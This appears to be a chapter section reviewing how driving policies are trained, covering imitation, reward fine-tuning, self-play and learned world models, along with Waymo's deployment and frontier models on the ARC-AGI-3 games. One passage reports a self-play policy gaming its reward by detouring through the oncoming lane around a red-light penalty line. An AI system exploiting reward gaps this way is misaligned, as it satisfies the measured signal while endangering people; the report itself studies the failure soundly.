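
### Adding a reward to imitation

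In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of driving that Waymo's researchers had recorded in San Francisco. Training used ten-second scenes in a simulator where all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A simple reward penalised the car for coming within about a metre of another road user or the edge of the road. The main method maximised this reward plus a weight λ times the average log-probability of the expert's recorded actions. Both terms guide the policy in situations like those in the recordings, but elsewhere the reward is its main guide.

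The researchers compared this method with behaviour cloning, with reward alone, and with closed-loop imitation, in which the policy drives in the simulator and is trained to drive as in the recordings. They trained all four policies in the table on the tenth of scenes that another network had rated most likely to lead to a collision. A failure is a collision or driving off the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to human |
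|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The paper's main claim is that the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation on the hardest scenes. On those scenes, behaviour cloning failed more than twice as often as the combined method, and closed-loop imitation, which adds practice without a reward, closed about half of that gap. Across all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method. The policy trained only on the reward drove slowly because the reward did not include progress.

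Some of the remaining failures occurred because the replayed traffic, as on NAVSIM, cannot react to the car. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into the car after the car had departed from the recording. Closed-loop imitation had 6 such collisions in 40 failures.

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of practice from the source of the training signal. They trained the same small network in several ways on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. One copy learned to clone the human drivers. Another practised in a simulator and was rewarded most when the car matched the human driver's position and speed. In tests with traffic that reacts to the car, the copy trained by cloning scored 32 out of 100 and the copy trained by practice scored 87.

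Human recordings supplied most of the training signal for both copies, although the practising copy was also penalised if it crashed, left the road or strayed too far from the human's path. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of practice, because the best imitation planner in the comparison scored 83 on the same test, and both copies received the car's own motion as an input, which can mislead a cloned policy. Adapting the encoders of three published imitation planners to the same training raised the planners' scores by 1 to 5 points.

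The practising copy had trained only in replayed traffic, where other drivers never reacted to it. When tested in traffic that did react, it still outscored every imitation planner in the comparison. The other cars in this test follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, and the result suggests that a policy can do well on the test with very little information about how drivers respond.

### From no completed routes to a quarter of them

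Small errors matter more on long drives, where one crash can end the attempt. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested driving policies on longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes average one to two kilometres and contain between 5 and 21 dangerous situations each. None of the imitation-trained policies completed a single route successfully. The researchers then fine-tuned two of them with a reward:

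| Vision-language model | Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Average share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | Imitation | 13.1 | 0% | 20% |
| InternVL2-1B | Imitation, then reward | 37.4 | 25% | 42% |
| InternVL3-1B | Imitation | 18.4 | 0% | 21% |
| InternVL3-1B | Imitation, then reward | 39.9 | 25% | 47% |

The imitation-trained model takes a camera image, the car's speed and navigation instructions, and predicts a path and a target speed. Shi and colleagues kept its vision encoder and language model fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a small network that corrects these predictions. The corrections move the path left or right at four distances ahead and raise or lower the target speed. At each step the car receives a reward for progress along the route, reduced by penalties for minor faults. A collision or red-light violation adds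 a further penalty and ends the attempt.

Training ran 64 copies of CARLA in parallel and collected 100 million samples in about six days. A run with 10 million samples and smaller batches failed to converge, and its driving score fell from 18.4 to 12.7. The larger runs used both more samples and larger batches, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The rise from 0% to 25% could come from a new ability or from better reliability. If a route has ten hazards and a policy handles each one correctly 60% of the time, it would complete the route in 0.6% of attempts. If training raised the rate to 87% per hazard, it would complete the route in 25% of attempts. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could give the starting policy many attempts at each hazard separately, as they do when testing language models on mathematics problems.

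Parts of the network were fixed during fine-tuning, so the policy could only use information about the scene that those parts already extracted from the image. This limits the possible explanations for the gain. Training changed how the policy used that information, and the small network may also have learned something about the consequences of each correction.

Gains were much smaller on Bench2Drive, whose routes average 150 metres. SimLingo, the imitation-trained system on which CLEAR is based, completed 67.3% of routes successfully, and the CLEAR version with the same vision-language model completed 68.2%, about two more routes out of 220. CLEAR had a higher success rate than SimLingo in situations that require giving way (69% versus 53%), but a lower one in those involving traffic signs (68% versus 83%) and only a slightly higher one in merging (57% versus 54%). The reward has the same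 optimum as the benchmark's driving score, so it is a good signal for these tests, but that does not show that it captures good driving on real roads.

### Learning to drive among copies of oneself

In self-play, copies of one policy control all or most of the cars in the simulator. When one car starts to move into another lane, another copy controls whether a nearby car brakes. The traffic therefore reacts, and its behaviour changes as the policy improves.

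Apple researchers trained GIGAFLOW this way in 2025, without any human driving data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. The comparison favours GIGAFLOW, which received exact positions instead of camera images and drove among copies of itself.

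GIGAFLOW also did well in traffic it had not trained with. Sisask and colleagues list driving scores of 92 to 99 out of 100 on three CARLA benchmarks, although GIGAFLOW had trained on CARLA's maps. Waymax, a simulator that uses recorded real roads, is a better test of transfer. In Waymax, where the other cars followed a simple rule, GIGAFLOW collided in 0.43% of scenarios.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained a much smaller policy, with about 50,000 parameters, on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. Each simulated car started at a real car's recorded position and had nine seconds to reach that car's final position. It received a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. After a day of training on one graphics processor, the policy reached 99.8% of its goals in 10,000 new scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44% and an off-road rate of 0.31%. Its results on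 the training scenes were almost the same, so it had not just memorised them.

Leading simulated drivers trained by imitation collide in 5–6% of scenes and leave the road in 6–12%, but their task is to drive like humans, not to reach a given point. Even at a collision rate of 0.44%, a car driving continuously would collide about once every half hour.

These policies receive lists of positions and speeds, which a car with cameras must infer from images. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues extended self-play to camera-style input in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws the view from each car using plain boxes for vehicles and strips for lanes. Training a large image-based policy by trial and error would take too long, so they first trained a small teacher on positions and speeds, using rewards and self-play over 25 billion steps. An image-based student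 then controlled all the vehicles. From each state the student reached, a copy of the simulator ran the teacher forward, and the student learned to predict the teacher's path.

This is DAgger with a reward-trained expert instead of a human. The student learns by imitation and from its own mistakes, and the reward affects it only through the teacher. To move the student to real images, the researchers adjusted its vision component until real photographs produced nearly the same internal features as matching Gigapixel images. They left the planning component unchanged.

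They tested the result on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets and lets the car drive through them. The table compares ways of training a student that outputs a single path:

| Training in Gigapixel | HUGSIM driving score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 18.6 |
| DAgger, with one car controlled by the student | 30.1 |
| DAgger in self-play | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the student drive and correcting its mistakes. Self-play added about three points, and some of that may come from the extra data it produces, since every car in a scene supplies examples. HUGSIM therefore provides only weak evidence that practice with reacting drivers taught the student how drivers react.

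A stronger version of the student, which proposes 64 paths and picks one, scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. But in the hardest scenes it scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the human-trained version. Rowe and colleagues found that the self-play policy often yielded to aggressive drivers and got stuck, while the human-trained policy tended to drive fast enough to escape them. The human-trained policy's collisions averaged 5.3 metres per second and the self-play policy's averaged 2.0, so a higher score did not mean safer driving. In Gigapixel, behaviour cloning levelled off at about 100 million steps, much as it did in the NVIDIA study, while self-play training continued to improve.

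### Missing rewards and unfamiliar conventions

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system like GIGAFLOW for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. Their better policy, a network of 638,000 parameters, practised for the equivalent of 57 years. It scored only 17 to 29 on the three CARLA benchmarks, even though it collided with other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. They examined its failures, which show how reward training can go wrong.

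Some failures came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised the car for crossing that line. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving round the line through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. More training on the same reward would not discourage them, because the policy loses less reward by taking the detour than by waiting.

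The other 84% came mostly from a mismatch between simulators. The lights changed after the car had crossed the line but while it was still in the junction, which the training simulator allowed but CARLA counts as a violation. Early policies also took sharp bends at impossible speeds until Sisask and colleagues limited the tyres' grip. Later policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied how strongly each training car responded to its steering and acceleration.

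The policy also developed conventions that differ from human ones. In 63 test scenes, a car on a side road with a stop line was on course to collide with a car on the main road. They never collided, but the car with priority gave way in 59% of cases. At pedestrian crossings, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it usually passed behind them without stopping, and in 15% of cases it drove across in front of them.

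These habits work among copies of the same policy, which share them, but are dangerous among people who expect the car on the side road to wait. The policy also relied on cooperation that other cars did not provide. In some CARLA scenes, it pulled out to pass a stopped vehicle and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and did not move again.

Better reward formulas would fix some of these problems. For example, a formula could penalise entering the junction by any lane while the light is red. Other problems are harder, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general formula for whether a car has yielded at a stop line. A person watching a short clip could usually tell, so a reward model could learn the convention from people's comparisons of complete manoeuvres, without anyone writing down the rule. The simulator would still supply the reactions of other cars. However, a policy could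 learn to exploit gaps in the reward model, just as it exploited the gap beside the red line.

Another approach keeps the policy close to human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that only maximise rewards may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for actions that a large model trained on human driving considers likely. This model has a similar role to the reference model in RLHF. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that tying the policy to recorded behaviour restricts what self-play can discover. The restriction may be worthwhile for conventions, because a better rule for yielding is useless if other drivers do not follow it.

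### Whether the policy keeps the consequences

When a self-play policy edges towards a van, the simulator computes the van's next position, so the policy does not have to predict it. The algorithm then makes the action more or less likely according to the reward that followed. The simulator contains a transition model, but nothing in this procedure copies it into the policy.

The policy might still learn a world model because it helps the policy choose better actions. The agent that learned Sokoban from rewards formed plans that affected its moves, even though it was never trained to predict anything. Driving at a junction is similar because the best action now can depend on where several vehicles will be a few seconds later. But a policy could also learn to brake when it sees a certain arrangement of cars, without storing what would happen if it did not brake.

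Training often includes a second source of predictive information, because the algorithms used for self-play also train a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. A good estimate depends on how traffic will respond, although it combines all the consequences into one number. In Cornelisse and colleagues' network, the policy and the value function share all but their final layers, so features that help predict a collision are available to the policy, whether or not it uses them. GIGAFLOW used separate networks for the policy and the value function.

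Low failure rates also do not show that a policy has an internal world model. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy reached nearly all its goals, although it sees only the current moment. By Nayebi's argument about memory, it would have failed in scenes that depended heavily on what another vehicle had just been doing, so such scenes must have been rare or unimportant in this test.

Self-play policies come closer than most driving systems to the agents in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because they accept different goals. The policy trained for Tartu receives a series of waypoints and numbers that set how much weight to give collisions or discomfort. However, it receives only two waypoints at a time, and the theorem's bound is uninformative for two-step goals. The waypoints also concern the car's own position, not what other drivers will do.

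Sisask and colleagues made one direct test of what their policy uses. They repeated the 63 stop-line scenes with the stop lines hidden from the policy, and its yielding changed in only one. The policy apparently did not use the stop lines, although it had received them as input throughout training. This tested the use of an input, but researchers could use the same approach to look for a transition model, which would make predictions. Jeon and colleagues used probes to find predictions of other vehicles' paths in policies trained by imitation. In a self-play policy, researchers could look for separate predictions of how the van would respond to each action, then alter one and see whether the car's action changed.

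### Choosing a path by predicting the view

A system can avoid this uncertainty by using a separate transition model to choose actions. LeCun has long argued for this design and helped develop a version for driving, described in *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network to predict how the view from a car's front camera changes as the car moves. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of its pixels.

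An existing vision network, which stays fixed, turns each image into a grid of feature vectors. A projector then compresses the grid to one sixteenth as many vectors, each a quarter as long. A predictor uses two seconds of these compressed images and the car's next movement to estimate the compressed image half a second later. Training on prediction error alone would favour a projector that compressed every image to the same vectors, since these would be perfectly predictable. An extra term in the training objective prevents this by keeping the compressed images spread out.

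To plan, the system takes a fixed set of candidate paths and runs the predictor eight steps ahead for each one. If ẑᵢ is the predicted description after path i, and z* is the description of a goal image, the system chooses the path that minimises

Cᵢ = ‖z* − ẑᵢ‖².

Zhu and colleagues did not train a driving policy for this test. With 256 candidate paths, the system scored 67.3 on NAVSIM v2, a later version of the benchmark used in many preference-tuning studies. With 8,192 candidates, it scored 72.9, and its chosen paths ended an average of 2.8 metres from the human driver's endpoint. Evaluating 8,192 candidates took 18 seconds per scene, which is too slow for driving, while evaluating 256 took 0.8 seconds.

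The goal image was the real photograph taken from the human driver's car four seconds later, which a car on the road would not have. The photograph shows where the human went and how other road users had moved by then, so the system only had to work out which path would lead to that view, not decide what to do. Zhu and colleagues chose this set-up to test the world model separately from any policy, and the test shows that the model contains information about how the car's movements change the view from the car.

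It is weaker evidence about other drivers. Much of the change in a camera's view over four seconds comes from the car's own motion. Each recording also shows how traffic responded to only one path, so how it would have responded to the other candidate paths is unknown. A model could score well by predicting the road and the parked cars accurately, even if it predicted the same movement for the van whatever the car did.

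In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues discarded the predictor, which had served as the transition model. They kept the projector and trained the network to imitate human drivers. The network scored 85.4, compared with 80.2 for one whose projector had started from random values. Learning to predict had therefore produced a useful representation of the scene, but with the predictor removed, the gain does not show that the imitation policy used a transition model.

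*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) uses predictions without a goal image. A driving network proposes and scores 32 paths, a world model predicts a compressed future for each, and the system adjusts the scores using those predictions. This comes closer to planning as LeCun describes it. The reported score is 94.1, but on the first version of NAVSIM.

| System | Score | Benchmark | Images available when choosing a path |
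|---|---|---|---|
| AD-E2E-JEPA as planner, 256 paths | 67.3 | NAVSIM v2, standard scenes | Past, present and true future |
| AD-E2E-JEPA as planner, 8,192 paths | 72.9 | NAVSIM v2, standard scenes | Past, present and true future |
| Imitation, random projector | 80.2 | NAVSIM v2, standard scenes | Past and present |
| Imitation, pretrained projector | 85.4 | NAVSIM v2, standard scenes | Past and present |
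| Self-play student with 64 paths | 50.1 | NAVSIM v2, harder scenes | No future images |
| ActWorld-JEPA | 94.1 | NAVSIM v1 | Past and present |

These scores can't be used to rank imitation, self-play and planning. The planner had access to the future, while the imitation policies trained on the kind of driving that NAVSIM scores well. The self-play student faced harder scenes, many of which start from positions a human driver would not have reached. It scored 50.1, against 48.3 for the same network trained on human driving. Even scores on the same scenes can differ for unrelated reasons. Zhu and colleagues list one system, WA-JEPA, at 88.0 before a correction to the benchmark's code and 91.7 after it. Two comparisons in the table isolate a single change, but each is within one approach. The planner scored 67.3 and 72.9 in runs that differed only in the number of candidate paths, and the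 imitation policy scored 80.2 and 85.4 in runs that differed only in how the projector was initialised. Most of these tests also score a short plan without simulating how the scene responds to the car, so they would reveal little about how well any of the systems handles a van that reacts.

### Practising inside a learned simulator

A driving policy can also be trained inside a world model. Engineers first train a network on driving data to predict what happens after each action, then train the policy on the network's predictions. Think2Drive (2024) uses reinforcement learning inside a learned model of CARLA and takes the exact positions of road users as input. Its successor, Raw2Drive, extends the approach to camera images. Shi and colleagues list Raw2Drive's success rate on Bench2Drive as 50.2%, compared with 69.5% for the best version of CLEAR. CLEAR was trained in CARLA itself, but it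 also began with a pretrained vision-language model and millions of expert examples, so the difference does not show that training in a learned simulator is less effective.

A driving policy can practise in a learned simulator using few resources, including in situations that would be dangerous to create on a road. The system needs this simulator, a transition model, to learn to drive, but the finished policy may not need it and could consist only of reactions. Anyone who claims that a car "has a world model" should therefore specify whether they mean the network that trained the policy or the policy that drives.

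Errors in the learned simulator can also become errors in the policy. If the simulator wrongly predicts that vans always brake, reinforcement learning will reward a car for cutting in. Recordings of human driving make this error likely, because drivers tend to edge over when the van looks ready to yield. To correct it, the simulator would need examples of cars that edged over when the van did not look ready to yield, or another way to separate the effect of edging over from drivers' reasons for doing it.

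## Deployed cars and frontier models

LeCun's best-known argument against relying on imitation and reward compares a self-driving car with a teenager. In his essay *Learning From Observation*, he points out that many people learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours of practice, while imitation learning takes hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning takes millions. He concludes that "clearly we're missing something big."

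The systems described so far fit the comparison. Waymo's imitation dataset contains 447,000 hours of driving, and the self-play policy for Tartu practised for about 500,000 hours.

LeCun attributes this to the teenager's world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a new driver who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery and could send the car into a skid. Such a driver can rule out a sharp turn without trying it. A policy that maps observations directly to actions would need examples of driving on snow, or practice in a simulator that included snow.

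In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asked "where are my Level-5 self-driving car and my domestic robot?" A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. LeCun is therefore making two claims, that machines learn to drive far less efficiently than people and that they still do not drive as well. He sometimes makes only the first. Gairola (2026), in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, reports him saying in February that no self-driving car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours.

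### What the teenager already knows

The teenager has also had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving. LeCun says in his lecture that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. At that rate, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 68,000 hours, and probably more, because older children sleep less. Waymo's dataset is about 22,000 times as long as the driving lessons but less than seven times as long as the teenager's waking life. Most of that life had nothing to do with roads, although it probably included many hours as a passenger.

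This reply weakens the claim that machines learn thousands of times more slowly, but it is compatible with LeCun's explanation, because he also thinks the teenager's advantage comes from earlier learning, most of it by observation. The disagreement is about whether pretraining on text, video or recorded driving can give a machine the same advantage.

The comparison also bears on fine-tuning, because a driving instructor mostly tells the learner which actions were good and which were not, much as a rater does. On LeCun's account, twenty hours of this is enough because the learner can already predict roughly what a car or a pedestrian will do next. If he is right, a little feedback can produce competent driving in a learner that already has a world model. The example doesn't show whether feedback could build a world model in a learner that lacked one.

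### Slow learning and good driving

A company can train a driving policy once and copy it to every car, so even a very inefficient training method could produce a good driver. LeCun accepted this in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview from his time at Meta, where he said it was "entirely possible that we'll have level-five autonomous cars without common sense".

Inefficient learning still matters when a car meets something rare. Nobody can record 100,000 hours of driving past each unusual arrangement of cones, lorries and workers. A person can often work out what to do because they know what the workers are there for. A car that needs many examples to learn might therefore drive very well on ordinary days but fail in situations its training hardly covered.

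### Where cars drive with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis now provide evidence about competence. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports that Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in 15 US cities, putting it far ahead of Tesla and its other American rivals. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* puts the figure for May 2024 at about 50,000 rides a week. Tesla, Zoox and Motional are also expanding.

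None of this amounts to level 5, because Waymo's cars carry passengers only within areas the company has chosen. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) describes a 210-square-mile service area that gained three neighbourhoods in November and still excluded trips to the city's main airport. The cars are driverless in that nobody inside is driving, but Waymo has remote staff who can answer queries from a car when its software has low confidence about how to proceed. A completed ride therefore does not show that the policy handled everything alone.

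*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents the company's claim alongside the concerns of California's regulators. The Los Angeles Times reviewed crash reports companies filed with the federal road safety agency. Crashes involving Waymo taxis in Los Angeles County tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023. About 80% of this year's crashes in the county caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury.

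Those percentages describe how bad the crashes were, not how often they happened, so they cannot show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. To test that, researchers have to compare crashes per mile on similar roads, because a mile of freeway is less likely to include a crash than a mile of city streets. They also have to count the same kinds of crash for both groups. People often leave small scrapes unreported, while a robotaxi company has to report many of them, so it is fairer to compare crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

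### The freeway ban

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes the two incidents that led to the ban. On 5 November, three of the cars drove into an active construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them. The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, with similar incidents in May. Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

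Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in all five areas that had them, and gave no date for resuming. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The company said its recent encounters with construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions. If so, its crash rate would not include them. A low crash rate is good evidence of safety in common situations, but it can fail to reveal dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash.

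The incidents look like the failures LeCun's argument predicts, because construction zones vary and traffic breaks are rare. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says that autonomous vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context". The cars may still have a transition model, however. A car might accurately predict how every vehicle around it will move and still not recognise that a row of cones closes a lane. It might also have learned the wrong convention, as the Tartu policy did at stop lines. An outsider cannot tell these causes apart without knowing what the car detected and predicted.

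### What trained the cars

Waymo's researchers have published work on imitation, reward and preference tuning for driving. The company also has a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes. But Waymo has not fully described the driving system in the cars that carry passengers, so we do not know how much of their driving comes from each training method, or from detailed maps and hand-written rules.

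The robotaxis therefore do not settle the argument, because the number of rides does not show how the cars choose their actions. If the cars plan with a transition model, their success supports LeCun's preferred design. If they react directly to what their sensors detect, their success suggests that a policy can achieve a lot without planning.

### Games without instructions

Frontier language models are easier to study, because ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes recordings of their play. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small video games that the player has never encountered. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves until it does. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game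 has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player had to learn in earlier ones.

To do well, a player needs to learn a transition model of each game while playing it. This differs from a world model stored in a network's weights during training. Training may instead give the network a general ability to build such models quickly, much as years of experience let a person pick up a new game in minutes.

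The scoring formula, which *Schema* (2026) gives, rewards players that need few actions. If a first-time human player typically takes *h* actions to complete a level and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for the level, up to 1.15. Each level's weight equals its number, and the total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, a model that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or about 5%. One that completes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

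People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From half a percent to 62.7%

ARC Prize compares models on 55 semi-private games that it does not release. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model's score, as later revised, was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

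All three results came from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With this harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

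The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models, but the 99.9% still has some meaning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. According to ARC Prize, the second harness changes what the model remembers but does not supply the rules of the games. A player that works out what a key does and then loses its reasoning has to work it out again, so the standard harness tests note-taking as well as the ability to learn rules.

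### Why earlier models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common failure was noticing what an action did but not turning that into a usable rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern.

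In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions even though it misunderstood what a click did. Its wrong theory was good enough for that level, but the second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. A badly wrong transition model can therefore be enough to reach one goal but not a series of different ones.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Some of the difficulty may have come from reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) translated five of the games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat each of them in about as many steps as people took, but the translation may also have made the important objects easier to pick out.

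### Rules written down during play

Later models wrote down usable rules. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 turned the games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. Astra noted where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. When ARC Prize let Astra write code, it wrote separate programs to find paths, fight guards and predict patrols in a maze game, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

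These notes resemble a transition model, but Astra's moves may not have depended on them. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in the notes and checking whether Astra's next moves followed the new rule, much as Bush and colleagues did with the plans inside their Sokoban agent.

The link is clearer in systems that plan with a written model. In *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a Python program that takes the current grid and an action and returns the next grid. This program is a transition model in the strict sense. Before each move that counts towards the score, it must reproduce every change observed so far. The system then uses the program to search for the shortest route to a goal, and carries out that route one move at a time. If the real game departs from the prediction, the system stops and GPT-5.6 Sol repairs the program.

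Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels, and 148 without its cycle of checking, exploring and planning. That cycle also helps the agent guess the goal, so the difference does not measure the value of the transition model alone. Skoutnev and colleagues found that discovering the rules was easier than discovering the goal, although Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the levels it completed.

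*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes another harness in which models write executable rules and keep a memory. The table compares results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, with the same model weights throughout.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and condensed history | 38.3% |
| General coding tools | 61.1% |
| NVIDIA's harness, with executable rules and memory | 85.1% |
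| Twin | 93.3% |

The Twin paper gives a lower starting score of 7.8%, but that comes from the semi-private games, so 13.3% is the better baseline. Harnesses are also easier to design for public games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier system developed mostly on one public game, and acknowledges that only private games can directly test how well the approach generalises.

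A program can also reproduce everything that has happened so far and still be wrong about what happens next. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested this with a system that learned a median of ten rules per game. The final rules accepted every valid change in sequences of play that the system had not learned from. An earlier version, before the system reorganised and simplified its rules, accepted 67–70% of those on unfamiliar screens. Very loose rules would also accept valid changes, but the system could not have used them to complete games efficiently, as it did with its own rules.

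These results conflict with part of LeCun's 2026 lecture. He said that agents based on language models map states to actions, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". Within months, such agents were writing programs that predicted the effects of actions and using those programs to search for plans. Skoutnev and colleagues add that agents in a rival system, PRO-LONG, sometimes built world models even though the harness did not require it.

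The conflict does not extend to driving. In his lecture, LeCun contrasts language, which he considers simple, with continuous and noisy data such as video, and says that a world model should not be an exact simulator. Twin works because each game follows fixed rules that fit in a short program, but no such program predicts whether the van will brake. ARC Prize also warns that its games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and do not represent the real world's complexity.

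### Which part of the training deserves the credit

Astra's scores refute the claim that pretraining and fine-tuning together have stalled on unfamiliar interactive tasks. They are not evidence that preference tuning in particular taught the model to discover rules. OpenAI says Astra draws on years of work in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and a score for the finished model cannot separate their effects.

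Outcome rewards are a plausible source of the improvement, because a coding agent rewarded for passing tests practises forming a theory, running a program and correcting its mistakes. Preference tuning could also have helped if judges compared whole attempts and favoured agents that explored carefully. Another possible source is practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, partly because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code without being given it.

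The results for GPT-5.6 Sol make credit even harder to assign. Its score rose from 13.3% to 93.3% without any change to its weights, so it could already write accurate models of new games when it scored 13.3%. Suppose developers had instead used preferences to train it to keep better notes, and its score in the standard harness had risen by a similar amount. The training would have appeared to create an ability to model new worlds, when it had mainly elicited an existing ability.

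A fair test would compare versions of one model from before and after each stage of training, all with the same memory and tools. It would also include a little practice with the game's controls, since a base model may fail only because it does not answer in the required format. Only the developer can run this test on models such as Astra, because outsiders do not have the intermediate versions.
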